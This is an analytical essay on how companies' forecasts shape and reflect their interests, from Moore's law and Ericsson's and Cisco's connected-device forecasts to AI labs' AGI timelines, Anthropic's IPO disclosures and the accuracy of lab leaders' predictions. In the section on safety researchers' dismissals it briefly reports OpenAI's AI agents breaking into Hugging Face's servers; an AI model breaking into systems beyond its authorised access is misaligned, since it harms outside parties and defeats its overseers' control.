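Gordon Moore published his forecast in 1965, when he worked at the chip maker Fairchild. Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, shows that his reasoning was economic. The cost of making a chip depended mostly on the silicon, so putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper. Beyond a certain number, however, defects ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. Moore worked out the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component in each of the previous few years, and found that this number was doubling annually. He forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which is ten doublings from about 64.

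Moore's 1965 forecast was quite accurate, but probably not because companies were trying to fulfil it. Looking back at 1975, Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". He did have inside information, because the last point on his graph was an unreleased Fairchild product, and he reckoned his position put him a year or two ahead of most people.

Moore's choice of data also made the trend look smoother. His 1975 graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he was plotting the limit of what manufacturers could economically make and no product in those years came close to it. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reproduced the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without this qualification, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

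In 1975 Moore forecast that the doubling time for the number of components on a chip would lengthen to about two years by 1980. Part of the past growth had come from designers using chip area more cleverly, and he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave little room for further gains from this. The new chips failed because natural radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once, sooner than he had forecast. Moore was right about the new rate but overestimated the number of components.

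People have used the name "Moore's law" for several rates, which give very different results over ten years.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| Popular press | 18 months | About 100 times |
| Moore, 1975 | 2 years | 32 times |
| Memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s, as Mollick measured them | 26 months | About 25 times |

Mollick concludes that Moore's law looked accurate for so long because people treated a series of different laws as one. Moore wrote that people came to use the term for almost anything about semiconductors that made a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The rate he forecast in 1965 was wrong after the mid-1970s, so that forecast was not accurate for forty years.

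### From forecast to timetable

The pace became steadier in the late 1970s, and Mollick attributes this largely to competition from Japan. A company's cost per memory chip fell as it made more of them, so the first to sell a new generation could undercut the others. American manufacturers delayed their 64K chips by trying out techniques meant for the next generation. Japanese companies, whose government had paid 40% of the cost of a joint research programme, improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

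Mollick argues that without Japanese competitors, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips. Companies therefore had to keep up with Moore's law whether or not they believed in it. They also had to avoid the Americans' mistake of aiming too far ahead of it.

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed his law as a tool to drive innovation, sell Fairchild's and Intel's chips, and beat other companies. Intel depended on outside suppliers for materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. This account is hard to reconcile with Moore's memory that nobody was paying attention in 1975. He may have played down his promotion of the law when he looked back thirty years later, or started to use it this way only after it became famous.

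The American industry turned the trend into a formal timetable in 1992, when it began the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government projected the technologies that chip makers would need over the next 15 years, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). They called the result a set of industry requirements, which is almost exactly the conversion van Lente described. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version lasted until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

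The roadmaps probably helped suppliers invest at the right time, but they can't have created the pace, because Mollick's 26-month doubling time comes from chips that mostly went on sale before 1992. Most likely, Moore noticed a real economic trend, competition then forced companies to keep to it, and the roadmaps made that easier. Moore himself came to think that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

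Coordination also had limits. Intel had as much reason as ever to keep Moore's law going, and more practice at it than anyone, but it couldn't get its 10-nanometre manufacturing process, planned for 2016, into volume production until 2019.

### Fifty billion connected devices

In April 2010 Ericsson's new chief executive, Hans Vestberg, repeated to shareholders the company's vision of 50 billion connections by 2020. Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010) quotes his reasoning that everything that would benefit from a connection would have one. Ericsson sold equipment to mobile phone companies, which would need more of it if cars, meters and machines went online.

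An Ericsson manager told IoT Global Network (2013) that the company's vision of 50 billion connected devices came out of a 2009 strategy review, in which it also decided to enter the business of connecting machines. Ericsson later launched a service for connecting them and announced that the service "paves the way for 50 billion connected devices in 2020".

Ericsson's white paper *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices* based its total partly on forecasts that by 2020 there would be 3 billion people with enough money to buy information around the clock, 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters. In mature markets, these people would typically own 5 to 10 connected devices each. If all 3 billion people owned that many, and every vehicle and meter was online, there would be between 19.5 and 34.5 billion connected devices. The rest of the 50 billion would have to come from the 100 billion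 processors that Ericsson expected manufacturers to have shipped by 2020, but the paper didn't estimate how many of these would be in use and connected.

The paper also listed six steps the industry had to take to reach the total, including roaming agreements between networks and better tools for software developers. It was therefore partly a plan and partly an attempt to recruit other companies to it.

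Cisco, which sells the equipment that directs internet traffic, published the same number a year later. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, forecast 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. Dave Evans was Cisco's chief futurist, and he presented the figures as cautious because they didn't allow for rapid advances in technology. He started with 500 million devices in 2003 and a Chinese study that found the internet doubling in size every 5.32 years. For 2020, seventeen years later, this gives:

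500 million × 2^(17/5.32) ≈ 4.6 billion

The method Evans described can't produce the forecast he published, which was 50 billion devices in 2020. It gives about 4.6 billion, less than a tenth of that. The discrepancy starts in 2010, for which the method gives 1.25 billion devices but the paper gives 12.5 billion. Growth at the same rate from 12.5 billion leads to about 46 billion in 2020, close to his forecast. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, but Evans may instead have used a separate count for 2010, since he attributed that year's figure to the explosive growth of smartphones and tablets.

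### The forecasts come down

Ericsson and Cisco later published much lower figures. Those in the table come from Cisco's traffic forecast, Total Telecom, IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) and IoT Business News' *Ericsson forecasts 20 billion connected IoT devices by 2023*.

| Published | Forecaster | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ericsson | 50 billion by 2020 |
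| 2011 | Evans, at Cisco | 25 billion by 2015; 50 billion by 2020 |
| 2015 | Ericsson | 26 billion by 2020 |
| 2016 | Cisco's traffic forecasters | 26.3 billion by 2020 |
| 2016 | Evans, after leaving Cisco | 30 billion by 2020 |
| 2017 | Ericsson | Over 30 billion by 2023 |

When Ericsson cut its forecast for 2020 almost in half, it claimed that the new figure confirmed it was "well on the way to reaching the vision of 50 billion connected devices", which makes sense only if the vision no longer has a date. In October 2015, Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, was still predicting 50 billion by 2020 (Fortune, 2015). Within about a year, the company's traffic forecasters published a figure little more than half as large. They also counted 16.3 billion devices and connections in 2015, well below the 25 billion Evans had forecast for that year.

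Nobody has an exact count of connected devices for 2020, partly because people disagree about what to include. *Missing 41bn IoT devices* (D'mello, 2020) reports an estimate of about 9 billion from Eseye, a company that sells connections for such devices. That is 41 billion below the forecast of 50 billion, but the gap is exaggerated because Eseye was counting the "internet of things", which usually excludes phones and computers, while the forecast included them. Adding roughly 8 billion mobile phone subscriptions and the world's computers and tablets gives a total of around 20 billion. By that rough estimate, the forecast was still more than double the actual number.

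Much of Ericsson's error concerned devices that would have used the kind of network it sold equipment for. According to Hunn's *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, the company's forecast of 50 billion devices included about 20 billion machines connected over mobile networks, and it later removed almost all of these. As with BT's futurologists, either the company's interests or its engineers' long experience with such networks could explain the error.

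Market researchers made large errors too. In 2016, the research firm IDC forecast 28.1 billion devices by 2020, not counting phones, tablets or computers. That was about three times Eseye's estimate. IDC doesn't sell network equipment, but it does sell research to companies that want to hear about growing markets. IEEE Spectrum also cites a 2013 survey of more than 1,600 experts, which found that people who marketed the technology or whose income depended on it were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

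The forecast may still have increased the number of devices by encouraging companies to develop and connect them, but it couldn't give customers a reason to use the connection. One analyst told IEEE Spectrum that perhaps only half of the cars and accessories built to go online ever did. Chip makers had an easier task because computer manufacturers almost always wanted more memory at a lower price.

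### Cisco's chief futurist

Several technology companies have employed futurists or published lists of predictions. Intel employed the futurist Brian David Johnson, and IBM published "5 in 5", a yearly list of five changes it expected within five years. Evans worked as Cisco's futurist and also published lists of predictions for the company. In an official biography, Cisco (2012) called his predictions "staggering" and said they rested on the idea that innovation was accelerating faster than most people estimated.

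His work also promoted Cisco's business. In the 2011 paper he wrote that Cisco had established itself by joining separate networks, and argued that the same thing was happening on a much larger scale with connected objects. A customer who accepted the forecast would have had good reason to talk to Cisco.

The predictions in Evans's *Top 25 Technology Predictions* (2009) vary widely in difficulty. He predicted that 35 billion devices would be online by 2010, nearly six for every person, but sixteen months later he put the 2010 figure at 12.5 billion in another paper. He also predicted that devices would outnumber people online by 2020, which would already have happened by 2010 if his first prediction had been right.

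Evans predicted that within two years the information on the internet would double every 11 hours, which is impossible because it would then multiply by about 40,000 in a week. He credited this prediction to the University of California at Berkeley and IBM, so he may have repeated it without doing the arithmetic. He also predicted brain implants by 2030 and the teleportation of particles by 2025. A generous scorer could count both as successes, but they required no foresight, because surgeons were already implanting electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease in the 1990s and physicists had teleported the state of a particle in 1997.

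### What accuracy measures when the forecaster can act

Suppose an electricity company forecasts that a country will have 10,000 public car chargers in 2030, and then builds them. The forecast is accurate, and a driver planning a journey can rely on it. But its accuracy is mainly evidence that the company had the money and kept its word. It doesn't show whether the company can predict something it doesn't control, such as how many people will buy electric cars.

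The same caution applies to NASA's high success rate in Mullins's study and to AI labs' research targets, because the labs can assign their own staff and computers to them. A fairer test of foresight would score these forecasts separately from those that depend on rivals, customers or governments.

Ideally, scorers would compare the outcome with what would have happened if the company had not published its forecast, but they can rarely know that. Moore's law allows a partial comparison because its first ten years came before companies planned around it. Moore's accuracy in that period is better evidence of his foresight than the industry's later success in meeting its own timetable.

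## Who makes forecasts inside AI labs, and what do the labs gain from them?

The best-known forecasts from AI labs come from founders and chief executives, not from foresight units like Shell's or BT's. Sam Altman usually speaks for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's forecast dates come mostly from two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, although The News International described Koray Kavukcuoglu as the lab's chief in November 2026. These leaders tend to give their forecasts in essays, talks and interviews.

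### Futurists, economists and policy staff

In February 2026 OpenAI made Joshua Achiam its "chief futurist". He had led its seven-member mission alignment team, which promoted the company's aim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) should benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded the team around the time of his appointment, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam planned to study how AI might reshape society, but it was unclear whether he would have any staff, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*.

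OpenAI's chief futurist was leaving by July, and the company had not named a successor, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Unless OpenAI has since filled the post, it lasted about five months. By comparison, Ian Pearson was BT's futurologist for sixteen years.

Anthropic is building something closer to a traditional foresight unit. In early 2026 it launched the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder who took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing teams, which test the limits of AI models, study how people use them, and track their effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the institute was also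 starting work on forecasting AI progress.

A separate public policy team under Sarah Heck argues for Anthropic's positions on subjects such as export controls. This separation should help, because the people forecasting AI progress don't also have to argue for those positions. Clark is one of the seven co-founders, who share control of a company holding 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An ordinary manager would find it hard to pressure him, but he has a founder's interest in Anthropic's success.

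### What the labs forecast now

The labs' forecasts are hard to compare because each one concerns a different kind of AI.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" possibly in one to two years, possibly much later | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence possibly in a couple of years | AI that could eventually run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than the best scientists |
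| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can |

Amodei gave his definition in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and his date in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Altman gave his forecast at a summit in New Delhi. The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's forecast, and Digg reported Legg's, which he called provisional.

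Hassabis and Legg may not disagree, because a machine could match a typical person long before it matched Einstein. Hassabis has proposed an Einstein test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity. By contrast, Achiam thinks society may already have entered an AGI era without fully noticing (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*).

Legg's forecast is the easiest to score because it has a probability and a deadline, although people could still argue about what a typical person can do. Amodei's is the hardest because "possibly much later" allows for almost any outcome. The Anthropic Institute's prediction of "far more dramatic progress" within two years has a deadline but no measure of progress.

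Altman has also announced targets. In October 2025 he said OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and he added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals. Such targets are closer to plans, like those of the British Post Office, than to predictions.

### Reasons to expect AI soon

Forecasting early dates can help a lab raise money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines Anthropic's share-sale documents, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. An investor who expected AI progress to stall next year would have little reason to finance such a company. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares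 jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

Staff have a personal stake too. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee with $2 million in shares could have sold $200,000 worth that day. If an exciting forecast raised the share price by 10%, the $2 million holding would gain $200,000 on paper. This doesn't show that anyone changed a forecast for money. People who join an AI lab and accept part of their pay in shares probably already believed in fast progress.

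Predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon may also help a lab recruit people who want to work on something historic, and get the attention of politicians who would otherwise deal with AI later. Anthropic announced the institute together with an expansion of its policy team, including its first office in Washington. Anthropic's case for export controls is stronger if very powerful AI is two years away than if it is twenty years away.

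The labs also give more public-spirited reasons for publishing. Anthropic argues that society will soon face large changes to jobs, security and law, and that the companies building the most advanced AI have information that people need to prepare and can't get elsewhere. It promises to report candidly and to listen to workers whose jobs are at risk. Day made a similar case for sharing Bell Canada's planning studies. The argument is good, and it also supports publishing forecasts of slow progress and the evidence behind each forecast.

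### Reasons to expect it later, or to be vague

If a lab forecasts that dangerous AI will arrive next year, regulators have a reason to act before then. If the AI then causes harm, people who sue the lab can use the forecast to argue that the lab knew about the risk. Some labs also have written safety policies that require extra precautions once their AI reaches a certain level, so forecasting that it will reach that level can cost them money.

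These pressures make it hard to predict which way a lab's interests will push its forecasts. On 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A cynic might call this advertising, because a call to slow down implies that the company's product is powerful.

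The State of AI, a commentary site, rejects the idea that marketing explains another warning before the share sale, by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves. The site argues that banks selling a company's shares don't want headlines about such warnings, and that a lab that recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes employ one who says so in public. This selection effect is a more plausible explanation than a marketing plan, but a warning can impress investors even if nobody intended it to.

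Readers of Anthropic's share-sale documents disagree about how alarming they are. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) highlights the warning that Anthropic's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger because it mentioned this risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary. Both readings can be right, because most of the risks in the 90 pages may be commercial.

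A lab with conflicting incentives might tell investors that progress will be fast and regulators that it will be slow. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test of stock analysts would suit this case well because it compares what the same people tell different audiences.

### Can staff publish unwelcome findings?

Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI had allegedly become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that at least two members of the team had left because of this reluctance, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is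 Hiding the Truth*.

Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He reasoned that OpenAI was putting AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the results. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an OpenAI statement defending the team's work as rigorous analysis of both benefits and disruption.

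A company that prefers to publish a problem only when it has a solution will publish fewer problems, so its published research will look more optimistic than its internal research. This would happen even if nobody were told to hide a result, and Kwon's memo contains no such instruction. The evidence that it happened at OpenAI is one named economist's message and some anonymous accounts. A finished study that OpenAI had refused to release would be stronger evidence. The dispute also concerned AI's effects on the economy, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI slants its forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

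The second dispute involved three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed by 1 October 2026. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain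 exactly what the researchers had done. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, gives both accounts.

In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

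The two accounts don't entirely conflict. People can break a written rule that their colleagues have long ignored, and a company can suddenly enforce it for good or bad reasons. Outsiders can't tell which kind of reason applied here without knowing what information the researchers shared.

None of the three worked as a forecaster, but the case matters for forecasts because outside evaluators need employees to explain internal data, and employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably explain less. However, according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, publicly taking a position on how fast the industry should move.

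### What changes when a lab sells shares

Under American law, buyers who sue for fraud in the sale of any company's shares generally have to show that someone lied or was reckless. The rules are stricter for an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public. The company has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable to buyers if that document contains an important false or misleading statement, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

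Suppose someone buys a share for $80 in an IPO, and the price falls to $50 after an important error in the S-1 becomes public. The buyer can sue the company for up to $30, minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. If 100 million shares lost the same amount this way, the company could owe $3 billion.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company doesn't sincerely hold it, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. A forecast doesn't break securities law just by turning out wrong. But a lab that forecast AGI by 2028 in its registration statement while its own researchers expected 2035 would be taking a serious risk, especially since the lawsuit could expose the researchers' forecast.

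Companies that are already listed have more protection. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which shields a forecast from private lawsuits in either of two cases:

- The company identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The person suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

Congress excluded IPOs from the safe harbour for forecasts, so Anthropic couldn't use it for the forecasts in its S-1, but may be able to use it for later ones. A company going public can still argue in court that its specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone, which is one reason the S-1 has 90 pages of risks. The IPO exclusion doesn't apply to current forecasts by Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and has been listed since 2004.

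Investors sue when they lose money, so a company faces more legal risk from excessive optimism than from excessive caution. An S-1 may therefore give later dates or vaguer forecasts than executives give in interviews.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out planned precautions for several levels of AI capability. Anthropic reaches the threshold for AI-driven research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress.

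Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the second route. Suppose Anthropic's models had improved by at most 10 points a year on some scale before AI contributed much to research. They would now have to improve by 20 points a year, and AI's own work would plausibly have to account for a substantial part of the increase. A doubling that came entirely from buying more chips wouldn't count. The trend also has to look likely to speed up further. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

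Anthropic changed its account of this threshold several times in the weeks before the IPO.

| 2026 | Document or event | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original S-1 | It might not identify a large acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
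| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |
| 19 November | Shares begin trading | |

The report of 9 November doesn't contradict the next day's filing, because the report is about one model, while Anthropic made the judgement in the filing "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The filing's declaration is therefore a forecast. It makes sense for a safety policy to take expectations into account, because tests reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is over.

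Careful lawyers seem to have made the change of 2 November. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Legal caution may also explain the declaration of 10 November, since an investor who learned of it only after buying shares could have complained that Anthropic left out something important.

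Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the declaration. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. News that AI was about to double the company's pace of progress would have pleased some investors. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and a company looking for publicity would probably have issued one.

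Reaching the threshold means extra work for Anthropic, which makes the declaration more credible. The company plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and strengthen its security and testing. That work is limited, however, because Anthropic lists more demanding measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone.

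Some outsiders thought Anthropic had already reached the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, came to that view four days before the declaration, after reading a report by her colleagues at METR. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, though withholding the information from competitors also helps Anthropic commercially.

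Anthropic's declaration gives no criteria for judging whether it came true. The company didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

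## How accurate have AI labs' forecasts been?

In the few cases that outsiders can score, AI lab leaders have tended to expect progress roughly a year too early. Most other forecasters expected it too late, and some missed by much more. The table lists five dated statements from Anthropic and OpenAI, with their results as of early December 2026. People remember these five because they were bold, so they aren't a fair sample of everything the labs have predicted.

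| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | December 2025 | Programmers gave agents whole tasks but supervised them | Depends on the reading |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | About 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | About 80% at Anthropic in June 2026 | Wrong, but hedged |
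| Altman, October 2025: OpenAI aims to have an AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI gave no public test | Can't be scored |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but people still lead AI research | Not yet due |

### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026). He expected a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and he didn't limit this to Anthropic's code. *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* compares the forecast with figures from larger companies. AI generated about 25% of Google's internal code in late 2024 and roughly 30% of Microsoft's by mid-2025.

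In October 2025 Amodei told a Salesforce conference that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, judges his original forecast "probably false in a straightforward sense" and criticises him for seeming to call it true without clearly withdrawing it. It also advises against relying on his offhand remarks about such figures. He has a reason to imply that his forecast came true and that AI is progressing quickly.

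Anthropic's later figures also cast doubt on the October claim. In June 2026, Claude wrote roughly 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its products and tools, according to Leodex's *Anthropic warns AI agents could soon improve themselves without human intervention*. Anthropic put the figure for September at over 90% in its October 2026 share-sale filing. If both figures measure the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 15 and 18 months after the forecast. Amodei may have been counting something else in 2025, such as all AI-generated code, including code that engineers threw away.

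The forecast was about a year too early at Anthropic, where it was most likely to come true. Anthropic could also help fulfill it by having its own engineers use Claude, but it had no such control over engineers at Microsoft or Google.

Webmatrices accuses Amodei of making the same six-month prediction three times, in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. That is a little unfair, because its headline for all three is about automating software engineering, which involves deciding what to build and checking that it works as well as writing code. But when a forecaster moves on to a harder milestone without admitting that the easier one came late, the record is hard to follow, a problem BT's timelines also had.

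### Agents, interns and Nobel laureates

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, though he had written only that the first agents might join the workforce. A strict scorer would require an AI system that does something like a whole job, while a generous one could count the coding agents that companies were using by the end of 2025. As with BT's and Kurzweil's predictions, the result depends on a scoring rule that nobody set in advance.

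Only one of the five forecasts resolved in the ledger by September 2026 was correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This 20% is not the AI labs' success rate, because the ledger collects the most prominent predictions, and its four misses include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists becoming obsolete.

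OpenAI's target of an AI research intern was due in September 2026, but whether it was met depends on what counts as an intern. If an intern is someone who sets up experiments that a senior colleague has thought of, AI probably met the target before the deadline. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. The result is much less clear if an intern has to find a question worth asking and answer it with occasional advice. OpenAI could have settled the definition in October 2025 by publishing ten tasks that its intern would have to complete.

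Anthropic gave its forecast of powerful AI to the White House in March 2025. It used the same standard as Amodei's essays, a Nobel Prize winner's ability in most disciplines. The forecast was good for mathematics. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But METR found that AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Weakness in AI research wouldn't make the forecast wrong, since it requires this ability only in *most* disciplines, but judging the forecast will require deciding which disciplines count.

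### Did everyone else underestimate AI?

Whether a year's error is large depends on how well other people did. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and "superforecasters", who have the best record at predicting political events. Many of the numerical forecasts came from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, and others came from surveys and published essays.

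| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task (in human working time) that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
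| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium-type mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores on both tests than the average forecaster did, so most forecasters were even less accurate. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI researchers did better overall, despite a poor estimate for mathematics.

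Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, though only slightly. He suggests that if they predicted something within six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months. Within Anthropic, Amodei's forecast about code barely fits this pattern.

Todd has a stake in his conclusion that the critics were more wrong than the companies. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he reports his own errors openly, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

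The short period is a bigger problem. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, and everyone who had hedged was wrong on almost every question for the same reason, which makes their errors closer to one mistake than to dozens. If the slower trend had returned, the superforecasters might now look more accurate than the company leaders.

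He also made an arithmetic error that other forecasters could easily repeat. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as two points of progress, which implied that the same amount of work would raise a score of 10% to 12%. On a hard test, scores tend to multiply at first, so 10% is more likely to become 20%.

Forecasters did better on other questions. The median forecasts in a survey that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked at the end of 2025 were mostly close:

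- On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%.
- On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60%, and the result was 72.6%.
- On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, they expected 62%, and the result was 82%.

The forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. So "almost everyone" depends partly on which forecasters you ask, although all three errors in this survey were in the direction Todd describes. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

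Some of the most cautious forecasts came from people who study AI risk and had no product to sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic.

AI labs' leaders were more accurate than people with nothing to sell, which suggests that the labs' interests didn't badly distort their forecasts. The most likely explanation is that the leaders had better information, such as results from unreleased models, but predicted developments somewhat too early. Their interests could explain the early dates, but so could optimists being more likely to work at AI labs.

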